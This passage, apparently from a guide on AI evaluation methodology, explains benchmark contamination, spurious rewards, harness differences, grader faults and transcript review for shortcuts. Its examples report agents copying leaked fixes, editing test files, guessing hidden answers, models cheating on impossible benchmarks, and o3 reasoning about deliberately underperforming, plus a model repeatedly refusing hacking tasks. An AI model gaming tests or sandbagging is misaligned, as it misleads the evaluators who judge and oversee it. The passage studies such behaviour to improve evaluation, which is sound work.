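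Shao and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to each problem. It makes a response more likely if its reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. They tried several ways of giving rewards and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 after 300 steps:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
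| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer that the model tended to give | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (each response had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Another control run set the chance of a reward to zero, which should leave the model unchanged, and it did. This rules out the software having used the real answers during training with random rewards.

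For comparison, a method that trains on a single example with its correct answer gained 26.0 points over the untrained model. This is a large gain, but only 4.6 points more than the coin toss produced.

The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse with random rewards. OLMo improved substantially only with correct rewards. Many researchers had tested new training methods only on Qwen models, so Shao and colleagues recommend trying a variety of models before drawing conclusions.

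The researchers suggested that random training brings out useful habits a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a Python program, although it can't run the program and has to work out the result itself. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0% of the time, which gives the overall score of 49.4%. After training, the share of responses with code rose above 90%.

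This habit can't account for the whole gain. If every response had contained code and the success rates had stayed the same, the score would have been 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards added 21.4 points, so the success rates must have risen too. The habit may have contributed less than 11.5 points, because code is probably more common on problems that suit it.

### Truncated problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen models had already seen the MATH-500 problems and their solutions. They tested this by showing each model only the first part of a problem and asking it to continue. One problem asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem exactly and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama 3.1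 8B made up a different problem.

The following table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
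| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test uses Llama and new problems as controls. Mathematicians use many stock phrases, so a model might complete some problems by guessing. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B were doing this, Llama should be able to do it too, and Qwen should be able to do it on new problems. Given 80% of the text, both models completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems. Given 60%, neither completed any. Qwen's 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500 is therefore very strong evidence that it had seen those problems. However, a benchmark's age doesn't reliably show whether a model has seen it, since Minerva Math dates from 2022 and Qwen could complete few of its problems.

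Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Shao and colleagues reported a lower score for Qwen, 49.4%, on the full problems. A model should not do better when 40% of the question is missing, so their starting score was almost certainly too low.

Memory alone doesn't explain an improvement, since the model had the same memories before training. Wu and colleagues link the two through clipping, a part of GRPO that discourages changes of more than about 20% to a word's probability in one update. If a word starts with a probability of 0.5, clipping restrains its rise at 0.6. If it starts at 0.85, the limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping has no effect on increases. Random training therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write, which on a leaked benchmark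 is often a memorised solution.

If this account is right, random rewards won't help on problems the model has never seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and kept 300 for testing. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on expressions with five steps, and these gains gradually disappeared as the expressions grew to ten steps. The researchers attribute the gains at five steps to the model learning the answer format.

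Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards not based on correct answers added at most 4.5. Each test has only 30 questions, though, so these figures amount to about three questions and one question.

### Other explanations for the gains

The arithmetic experiment changed the type of task as well as the novelty of the problems, because long sums with decimals are unlike competition mathematics. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for nearly correct answers, because exact answers were too rare for the model to learn from. A useful habit such as writing code might help on MATH-500 and do little for arithmetic, even if no test problems had leaked into the training data.

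Several other explanations compete with contamination. One is the low starting score, and Wu and colleagues provide some of the evidence for it. They found that Qwen's official chat template (the markers that separate instructions, questions and answers in a prompt) made the untrained models much worse, because these models had never learned to use it. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to the level it reached without the template. But a bad template can't be the only cause of a low starting score on leaked problems, and it doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model may need the right format to retrieve what it has memorised.

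In experiments by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, random rewards did not improve reasoning consistently and sometimes damaged it. They describe the gains as specific to certain models and settings, such as untrained Qwen models with a chat template, and argue that researchers should consider the choice of training algorithm before making claims about reasoning.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither contamination nor clipping is a sufficient explanation. They derive a mathematical bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that it gives the model no meaningful learning signal. Clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but this alone doesn't guarantee better scores. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. If Llama can gain on MATH-500, where it completed only 3.8%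 of the truncated problems, memorization is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the result is hard to compare with the earlier failures because some of the models they used were distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the practice problems with meaningless sequences of text. The researchers trained OLMo-2 on these sequences with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the sequence came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce. No model could have memorised solutions to these sequences, so training can have an effect without memory of the practice problems. Memory of the test problems could still raise the final score.

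Shao and colleagues had already analysed clipping in the earlier version of their paper, but the abstract of their February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation of how training strengthens existing habits. They also write there that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". So the dispute is now about the mechanism. Without settling it, an evaluator who sees a Qwen model gain 20 points on MATH-500 can ask for the gain from random rewards, the gain on newer problems and the starting score in a standard set-up.

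### Changes that should leave a score alone

Some edits to a test don't change the task. If a model can do arithmetic, it should get the same answer whether the question is about Anna's apples or Peter's pears. When a score drops after such an edit, the model may have been relying on memorized answers or on a shortcut. But the drop can also have other causes, which depend on what the evaluator changed.

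The order of the options is the easiest thing to change. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and has memorised the correct letter for another 30%, so that it scores 90%. After a random shuffle, a memorised letter is still correct a quarter of the time, and the score falls to 60 + 7.5 = 67.5%. But a model that has memorised the wording of the correct option would still score 90%, so a steady score doesn't rule out contamination. The evaluator should also leave out questions with options such as "both A and B", which a shuffle turns into nonsense. Order can matter even without memorisation, and Ananya mentions a study in which changing it alone affected the scores of 11 language models.

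Changes of wording are harder to control. Ananya also describes an experiment by Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues. They asked six models whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. They then paraphrased the second sentence, for example changing "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face", and asked again. They used only paraphrases that both people and models considered equivalent. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions.

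Part of any such drop comes from the choice of sentences. The researchers paraphrased only those that a model had classified correctly, so its score could only fall. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses among three options on the rest. It gets 60 + 13.3 = 73.3% right, and 18% of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If it guesses again after the paraphrase, it will get two-thirds of these wrong, and its score on the chosen sentences will fall from 100% to about 88% even if the new wording is just as clear. This could explain a change of 10% but not one of 58%. An evaluator can avoid the problem by paraphrasing a random sample, including questions that the model got wrong.

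### When the new items are harder

Fresh items are the strongest test for memorisation, because the model can't have seen them. They are also the easiest to misread, since a lower score may only mean that they are harder. Ananya describes a test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62, first in ordinary numbers and then in base 9, where digits carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 did far better on the ordinary sums. It might have memorised patterns rather than learned to add, but the base 9 sum is also harder. In ordinary numbers, 27 + 62 = 89 needs no carrying, whereas in base 9 the answer is 100 and needs two carries, so even a person who understood both systems perfectly would make more mistakes in base 9.

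The best protection is to give both sets of questions to models that can't have seen either. Suppose a new model scores 80% on an old set of 200 questions. The evaluator writes 200 new ones, and several models trained before the old set existed average 60% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones. The new set is evidently harder, so the new model's score should be lower on it too.

The new model should fall by less than ten points, because scores near the top of the scale move less. In the formula for expected scores, if the two sets have the same slope, a change in difficulty shifts the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount for every model. The older models fall from 60% to 50%, so their log-odds fall from ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to 0. The new model starts at 80%, where the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Its log-odds should also fall by 0.41, to 0.98, which corresponds to a score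 of 73%.

With 200 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference between the new model's two scores is about 4 points. If the model scores 70% on the fresh questions, it is only 3 points below the expected 73%, which is within one standard error. If it scores 55%, it is 18 points below, or more than four standard errors, and memorisation of the old set becomes a serious possibility. An evaluator who compared the 70% only with the model's 80% on the old set might wrongly conclude from the ten-point drop that the model had memorised the old questions.

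Keeping the difficulty constant is easier when a program generates the items, as in the arithmetic experiment. The program can produce any number of expressions with the same number of steps, and the evaluator can draw the old and new sets from them at random. This works for arithmetic and many puzzles, but not for questions that an expert must write.

### The same model from another provider

A model offered under one name should score the same whoever runs it, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several reasons why it may not. A provider may use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. The software that runs the model may have a bug, or the chat template may be wrong. Providers also differ in how much text they let the model read at once, and they can change any of this without notice.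 The Network considers the risk particularly high when evaluators host a model themselves.

To check for such a fault, an evaluator can send the same questions to two providers with the same settings and compare the results question by question. Suppose she sends 200 questions:

| | Right with provider B | Wrong with provider B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with provider A** | 120 | 24 |
| **Wrong with provider A** | 8 | 48 |

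The model scores 72% with provider A and 64% with provider B. If the two runs were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points, and a gap of eight points could easily be chance. But both runs used the same 200 questions, and 168 of them had the same result, so only the other 32 show a difference between the providers. If the providers were equally good, A would do better on about 16 of these, with a standard deviation of √32/2 = 2.8. A did better on 24, which is 2.8 standard deviations above 16. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred comparisons.

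This doesn't show which provider is at fault, or whether either is. Provider B might be running a compressed model, or provider A a newer version under the old name. If the developer has published a score obtained with the same prompt and settings, it can help her decide. The failures can help too. If most of the 24 questions that only provider A got right have unusually long prompts, provider B may be cutting them short.

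### One model on two harnesses

A model can get two very different scores on the same benchmark, and both can be correct. Suppose the publisher of a benchmark of interactive puzzles tests a new model twice. The model scores 63% with the publisher's standard harness and 99% with one the publisher adapted to it.

The publisher deliberately used different software for the two runs of the same model, which may explain a 36-point gap that would normally suggest a fault. The standard harness is the same for models from all developers. The adapted harness uses the developer's own features for managing the model's context, which is the text available to it at each step. In a long task, these features can determine which earlier moves and discoveries remain in the context. The publisher calls both set-ups harnesses, but managing context is the job of a scaffold, and a model with a different scaffold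 is a different system.

The 63% score is therefore the one to use when comparing the model with other developers' models. The 99% score is the better guide to what the model can do with its developer's own tools. Comparing the 99% with another model's score on the standard harness would be misleading, because the difference would reflect both the models and the software around them.

An evaluator can still use control runs to check whether a gap like this comes from the grading. An agent that does nothing should fail on both harnesses, and a recorded human solution should pass on both. If either control gives different results on the two harnesses, the harnesses grade differently. If both controls give the expected results, she can run each harness with the context features switched on and off, as far as the software allows, to see whether those features account for the gap.

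She also needs to know which system an expected score refers to. If she took 99% as the model's established score and then measured 63% on the standard harness, she could spend days looking for a fault that did not exist.

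## Reading the records of a run to explain a surprising score

Suppose an agent attempts 500 programming tasks once each. The evaluator expected a score between 50% and 66%, but the agent scores 74%. In her control runs, an agent that does nothing scored zero and the reference solutions passed, so the grader has no obvious fault. But she still doesn't know how the agent passed 370 tasks, and she has to read the transcripts to find out.

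A complete transcript starts with everything the agent received, including the task, the rules and the list of tools. It then records each step the agent took, with any written reasoning, the commands it ran and the output that came back. It ends with the submission, what the grader received and what it decided. Kirgis and colleagues, who used transcripts in their τ-bench audit, propose four principles for analysing them:

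1. Decide what the analysis should establish.
2. Confirm that the transcripts contain everything needed to establish it.
3. Write a rubric for labelling the transcripts, and check the labels against human readers.
4. Measure how the labels relate to success and failure.

### From a few transcripts to a count

Someone might analyze the records of a run to learn whether a score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real work, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The question affects which mistakes matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases mainly needs to avoid missing one, because a false alarm takes little time to dismiss. The evaluator in the example wants to explain a score, so she needs a good estimate of how often something happened. Both misses and false alarms would distort that estimate.

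She also needs the agent's complete instructions to tell whether it broke a rule. Kirgis and colleagues note that these can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each contribute some of them.

She starts by reading 20 successes and 20 failures, chosen at random, which is enough to find the cause of a large gap. The score is 16 points, or 80 tasks, above the middle of her range. If a shortcut explains the whole gap, the agent must have used it in at least 80 of its 370 successes, or 22%. The chance that 20 random successes include no such case is 0.78²⁰, or less than 1%. A sample this small would probably miss a rare shortcut, though. If the agent used one in only 1% of its successes, she would have an 82% chance of seeing none.

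In several of the successes, she finds that the agent came across the human programmers' repair and copied it. She needs a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows this behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a broad question, such as whether the agent cheated, and narrowing it while reading examples. Her final rubric might label a transcript as copying only if the agent saw the repair, the task did not provide it, and the submission relied on it.

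A language model then applies the rubric to all 500 transcripts. This scanner labels 100 of them as shortcuts. To check it, she reads 40 labelled and 40 unlabelled transcripts that she did not use to write the rubric. She agrees with 36 of the 40 labels, so the scanner's precision, the share of its labels that are right, is about 90%. She also finds two shortcuts among the 40 unlabelled transcripts.

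The scanner's recall, the share of real shortcuts that it finds, is about 82%. Two misses in 40 unlabelled transcripts suggest about 20 in all 400, and the labelled transcripts contain about 90 real shortcuts, so the total is about 110. Counting 36 of 38 shortcuts as found would give 95%, which is too high because it ignores that the unlabelled group is four times as large as the labelled one. The 82% is a rough estimate, since two misses in 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 17%, or from a few missed shortcuts to nearly 70.

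### Relating shortcuts to the score

The evaluator reads the remaining labelled transcripts and confirms 90 shortcuts in all. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting such cases separately for successes and failures before attempting anything more complicated:

| | Confirmed shortcut | No shortcut found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 82 | 288 | 370 |
| Failed | 8 | 122 | 130 |
| Total | 90 | 410 | 500 |

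The eight failed attempts did not inflate the score, because a failed task adds nothing to it. If all 90 shortcuts had been in failed attempts, the agent would have passed 370 tasks without shortcuts, and the evaluator would need another explanation for the 74%. Failed shortcuts may even lower a score by using up time the agent could have spent on the task.

The 82 successful shortcuts added at most 16.4 points (82/500). If the agent would have failed all of those tasks without the shortcut, its score would be 57.6%, well inside the expected range, but it might have solved some of them anyway. Discarding all 90 transcripts instead gives a score of 288/410, or 70.2%, still above the range. Whether the gap disappears therefore depends on whether shortcuts are counted as failures or discarded.

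A risk ratio compares the success rates of attempts with and without a label. Here the agent succeeded in 91% of the attempts with a shortcut and 70% of the others, a ratio of 1.3. Kirgis and colleagues warn against treating such a ratio as a causal effect. The agent may have looked for the repair mainly when a task was too hard for it, in which case its honest success rate on those tasks would be far below 70%. The evaluator can better estimate the shortcut's effect by removing the repairs from the test environment and running the 90 tasks again.

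### CAISI's search for shortcuts

In December 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published the results of a search for cheating in its own past agent evaluations. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the scanner it used. Three language models read each transcript along with a rubric for that benchmark, the original grade and the intended solution. Each model names any shortcut it finds, points to the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case only if the average confidence was at least 5. People then checked each successful shortcut that CAISI reported.

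The following table gives the confirmed cases for which CAISI published counts, with the most that they could have added to each model's score:

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Successful cases | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Satisfying the tests without a general repair | o4-mini: 5 | 1.0 point |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Looking up a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.4 points |
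| Cybench (40 tasks) | Finding a published solution online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | GPT-5: 7.5 points, o3: 2.5 points |

Cybench consists of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string. The effects in the last row assume one attempt per task, but CAISI ran some models several times, which makes the effect smaller. With five attempts per task, three successful shortcuts would add at most 3/200, or 1.5 points.

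The five SWE-bench Verified cases can't explain a surprising score for o4-mini, because an evaluator who expected 50% and measured 60% would have to account for about 50 tasks. A few shortcuts matter much more on small benchmarks. CAISI also used 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, and several models caused the required effect without using the security flaw that the task specified. Each task is worth 6.7 points, and at least three had loopholes that more than one model exploited.

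These counts are minimums. Human reviewers removed false alarms from the reported successes, but CAISI warns that its scanner may have missed other successful shortcuts. If the scanner found only half of o4-mini's, the largest effect would be two points instead of one.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files eight times, which never helped because the harness restores the files before grading. An evaluator who counted attempts without checking whether they succeeded would have greatly overestimated the effect on these scores.

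### The IQuest-Coder correction

Another model, from the openly released IQuest-Coder-V1 family of coding models with up to 40 billion parameters, gained far more from a shortcut on SWE-bench Verified. *IQuest-Coder-V1*, an independent technical review, reports that the developers first claimed 81.4%, then repeated the evaluation in the benchmark's official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The developers' *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) also gives 76.2% for the 40B-Loop-Instruct version.

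The first evaluation used outdated copies of the test environment. These copies included changes that programmers made to each project after the problem was reported, so the model could look up later versions of the code.

On 500 problems, 81.4% is 407 correct and 76.2% is 381, a difference of 26. The model may have used the shortcut on more than 26 problems, because it may have looked up some repairs that it could also have written itself, and these would not lower the second score. Some of the difference may be chance, since scores can move by 1 to 3 points between identical runs. To separate chance from the effect of the shortcut, someone would have to find the problems that the model solved only in the first run and check those transcripts for lookups.

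The original score should have attracted attention anyway. It came from a fairly small model and was higher than 80.9%, which OpenAI gave as the best score on the benchmark in February 2026. The corrected score is more plausible, but it also comes from the developers, and according to the review, few outsiders have tested the models.

CAISI had searched its own runs for the same shortcut and found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes, but never at the fix for the problem it was working on. The same kind of leak can therefore greatly affect one model's score without measurably affecting another's. Removing the leak beforehand is simpler. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes Epoch's version of the benchmark, which has no network access and deletes all project history from after the problem was reported.

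### Refusals and tool faults

Transcripts can also explain scores that are too low. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute studied nine models from two developers. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking puzzles, which gives 6,390 transcripts. The agents had tools for using a command line, running Python programs, examining compiled software and submitting answers. The study identifies the developers only as A and B, and numbers each one's models from oldest to newest.

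The researchers first read failed attempts at ten of the tasks. Some models refused outright. Others made an initial attempt, then stopped and asked the user for help or declared the task impossible. The researchers then measured how common these problems were, mostly with simple counts.

The most serious problem showed up in the transcript lengths. About 30% of the transcripts from model B4 were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 typically submitted an apology as its answer. The scaffold marked this wrong and let the model continue, so B4 refused again. Over 710 attempts, B4 used the submission tool about 60,000 times, about 85 per attempt. A simple search for a common refusal phrase also found it in 30% of B4's transcripts.

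The Institute did not rerun the tasks, so it is unknown how much the refusals lowered B4's score, but the effect depends heavily on how they were spread across tasks. The headline score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Suppose B4 has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. With ten real attempts, it would succeed at least once 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. With three refusals and seven real attempts, the figure falls only to 1 − 0.8⁷ = 79%. But if it refuses all ten times, it has no chance. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used the command line or Python, which suggests that its refusals were concentrated on certain tasks, for which the score is a poor measure of its ability.

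Other models had trouble with the scaffold. An agent following the instructions should call a tool in nearly every message, but models B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75% of theirs. Each time a model didn't call a tool, the scaffold sent a message telling it to continue, which used up part of the model's limited context. The researchers think different prompts might have raised these rates.

They also found that two of developer A's reasoning models produced very few reasoning tokens, even with reasoning effort set to high. An evaluator can discover this by counting tokens, and it could mean that she is testing a weaker configuration than she intended. It doesn't establish a fault, though, because a model may adjust its reasoning to each step.

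Low scores sometimes have causes that appear only in a model's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would be penalised. An evaluator who saw only the answers would probably have concluded that o3 was bad at physics. The UK AI Security Institute's automated scan did not include written reasoning, so it could not have found such a case.

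### Correct work marked wrong

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's leaderboard team in December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% with the team's own scaffold. When Nicholas Carlini ran the model with Claude Code, a scaffold made by the model's developer, it scored 78%. He also found that the grader had rejected several correct answers. After the team checked these by hand, the score rose to 95%.

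Kirgis and colleagues describe this as an underestimation of 17%, but the original figures show that they mean percentage points (95 − 78 = 17). The shortfall was 18% of the corrected score, and the correction raised the earlier score by 22%. The 17 points exclude the much larger gain from changing the scaffold, which was not a grading error.

One cause was the way the benchmark allowed for small differences in numerical results. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. With three runs, the standard formula is

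mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3), or about mean ± 5*s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. If they are 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, *s* is 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. But if all three are exactly 0.8213, *s* is zero and so is the width of the interval. An agent whose computer rounds the last digit differently then fails. The grader was strictest on the papers whose results were easiest to reproduce.

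Other tasks had vague instructions, and the grader rejected some valid interpretations. In all, the team regraded eight tasks and removed a ninth because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. These counts don't quite match the scores. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives 77.78% (35 of 45 tasks) before the correction and 95.5% (42 of 44) after it. If the agent had originally failed all nine tasks, it would now have 43 passes, which is one more than the corrected score implies, or 2.3 points. Either it had already passed one of the eight regraded tasks, or it had passed the removed task despite the missing dataset.

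Many of these faults had little effect when the best agents scored about 20%, because weak agents rarely gave a correct answer for the grader to wrongly reject. Evaluators should recheck a grader that worked well for older models, especially on the few tasks that a strong model still fails.

The correction also makes comparisons harder. The leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 62.2% with the same scaffold comes from automatic grading alone, and some of the answers marked wrong may also be correct. When reviewers reread only a model's failures, they can raise its score but never lower it. A fair correction applies the same checks to every model and includes a sample of successes.

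A similar fault affected METR's measurements on HCAST, a set of software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. According to Kirgis and colleagues, who cite a 2025 post by METR, a scoring bug made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. They do not say whether this refers to the model's success rate or its time horizon. A 16% error in the success rate could be in percentage points or a proportion, while an error in the time horizon must be a proportion because a horizon is a length of time. Even a published horizon of 100 minutes could become either 116 or 119 minutes, depending on whether the 16% is a share of the published value or the corrected one. Before using a figure like this, an evaluator should look for the uncorrected and corrected scores.

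METR has since removed or updated 40% of its original tasks. When it expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it removed 15 of the old tasks and updated another 53 (METR, 2026). METR says that these tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easily exploited loopholes. For 13 of the 53, it changed only the estimate of how long the task takes a person.

### How accurate scanners are

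Few evaluators have published error rates for their scanners. The UK AI Security Institute only spot-checked its scanner's labels, and CAISI reports several changes that made its scanner more reliable but doesn't say how reliable it became. The 2026 τ-bench audit is an exception, reporting 66% precision and 92% recall for GPT-5 as a reviewer, and 73% precision and 96% recall for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

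Precision would be much lower for rare events than in the audit, where half of the tasks were faulty. Claude wrongly marked 36% of the sound tasks. At that rate, if only five of 498 transcripts contained a shortcut, it would wrongly mark about 177 transcripts, and fewer than 3% of its marks would be correct even if it caught all five shortcuts. The error rate could be higher or lower for shortcuts than for faulty tasks. But an evaluator who tests her scanner on a sample with many shortcuts should expect lower precision on a run with few.

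Some false alarms are acceptable if people check the results. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a scanner that marks too much, for example every success that differs from the intended solution. Human reviewers can then dismiss the false alarms and use them to improve the rubric, whereas they will never see a case that the scanner missed. CAISI found three other changes helpful:

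- It gave the scanner examples of what to mark and what to leave alone.
- It included the intended solution, which prevented many false alarms on hacking puzzles.
- It looked for transcripts on which the three models disagreed, and clarified the rules that had caused the disagreement.

A scanner's misses are harder to measure, because an evaluator needs transcripts known to contain a shortcut. These might come from tests that can't be passed honestly. CAISI mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. Since any success on such a test must involve a shortcut, the share of successes that a scanner flags estimates its recall, at least for that kind of shortcut.

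Even a perfect scanner can miss memorisation, because it may leave no trace in the transcript. A model that memorised a repair during training may write the correct code, and the transcript will look as if the model had worked out the repair. Truncated questions and newly written items are better tests for memorisation.

Cost limits how many transcripts can be searched. The UK AI Security Institute used GPT-4.1 to check each message separately, because this was more reliable than giving it whole transcripts. Searching 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30, and all ten searches cost £300. At the same price per transcript, searching all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 for one kind of statement and £21,000 for ten. The actual cost would be lower, because successful attempts tend to be much shorter.

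Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a transcript is cheaper than producing one, which matters to an evaluator who might otherwise spend a fixed budget on more runs. An agent normally rereads the whole conversation at each step. If it takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it reads about 5 million tokens, while a scanner that goes through the finished transcript once reads 100,000. Providers often charge less for repeated text, and a scanner may need several passes, so the actual cost difference is smaller than 50 to 1. More runs would also be little use when a score is far outside its range, because they would repeat the same fault.

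### Disputes over legitimate solutions

A scanner needs a definition of a shortcut, and reasonable people can disagree about what it should be. CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as a shortcut, even if the task stated no rule against it and the model could not have known. This definition is suitable for explaining a score, because an unintended solution can make a test measure the wrong thing even if the model did nothing wrong. The same count would be an unfair measure of the model's honesty.

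CAISI found that its instructions had been unclear. On Cybench, it had not told models that they couldn't look up solutions online. On CVE-Bench, it had not told them that they must use the specified security flaw, and it had forbidden them to look up more information about the flaw. That ban was too strict, since human researchers would often download a program's source code to study it. CAISI rewrote the rules to allow such downloads and to require use of the specified flaw. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the scanner.

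One argument for counting every success is that a customer may not care how an agent repaired a program, and finding a better method is a useful skill. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere. An agent that copies a repair from a test environment can't do so when the repair doesn't exist yet. Their reasoning is convincing for leaked answers, but less so for unusual methods that would also work outside the test. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by a correct method that the benchmark's creators had not expected, and the reviewers were right to give it credit. A scanner that flagged every departure from the intended solution would have flagged these successes too.

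Shortcuts can also distort comparisons between models. If the instructions don't forbid a shortcut, a model that avoids it anyway may score lower than an equally capable model that takes it. An evaluator who finds such cases after a run can calculate the score with and without the disputed solutions. If a model passes 8 of 15 tasks and two of those solutions are disputed, the scores are 53% and 40%.

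## Deciding whether a surprising score is an error

Control runs and transcripts often explain a surprising score. When they don't, the evaluator has to compare two unlikely possibilities. Either something in the evaluation went wrong without leaving an obvious trace, or the model is much better or worse than she expected. She can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

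### The probability of an artefact

Let *q* be the probability, before the run, that an artefact will seriously distort the score. Let *A* be the probability density of the observed score if there is an artefact, and *N* its density if there isn't. (A density measures how likely scores close to a given value are.) Then

probability of an artefact = *qA* / (*qA* + (1 − *q*)*N*)

Take the maths model again, which had an expected score of 62%, based on its capability, and scored 85%. Suppose that about one in ten of the evaluator's past runs had a serious artefact, so that *q* is 0.1. Artefacts can move a score a long way in either direction, so she assumes that distorted scores are spread normally around 62 with a standard deviation of 20 points. Undistorted scores are also spread around 62, but with a standard deviation equal to the uncertainty of her prediction. In the worked example this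 was about 7 points. The table shows what happens if it is really 12:

| | Deviation of 7 points | Deviation of 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of 85% from the prediction | 3.3 deviations | 1.9 deviations |
| Density at 85% with an artefact (*A*) | 0.0103 | 0.0103 |
| Density at 85% without one (*N*) | 0.000258 | 0.00530 |
| *A* divided by *N* | 40 | 1.9 |
| Probability of an artefact | 82% | 18% |

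Both columns use the same score and the same assumptions about artefacts, but the evaluator's confidence in her prediction differs, and this reverses the verdict. If she is confident in her prediction of 62%, a sound run has almost no chance of reaching 85%, so even an uncommon fault is a better explanation. If she is less confident, a sound run will differ from her prediction by this much about one time in 18. Sound runs also outnumber distorted ones by nine to one, so a sound run is the more likely explanation.

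By the error rates given earlier, prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 7 points when the prediction uses half of a model's other scores, and about 10 points when it uses a single capability number. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability of an artefact is 29%. An evaluator who has only a capability number but assumes the accuracy of the better method will therefore treat the score as an artefact when it is probably genuine.

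The probability of an artefact also depends on the prior. With a deviation of 7 points, a prior of 3% gives a probability of 55%, and a prior of 30% gives 94%. Few evaluators have records good enough to choose between these priors, so the 82% is best treated as a rough guide to how much investigation the score needs.

She can update the probability of an artefact as she investigates. Suppose she reads the transcripts and finds nothing wrong, and that such a reading misses a real artefact one time in four. The odds of an artefact then fall to a quarter of what they were, so 82% becomes 53% and 18% becomes 5%. At 5% she could reasonably stop, but at 53% she needs a stronger test, such as newly written questions.

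### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

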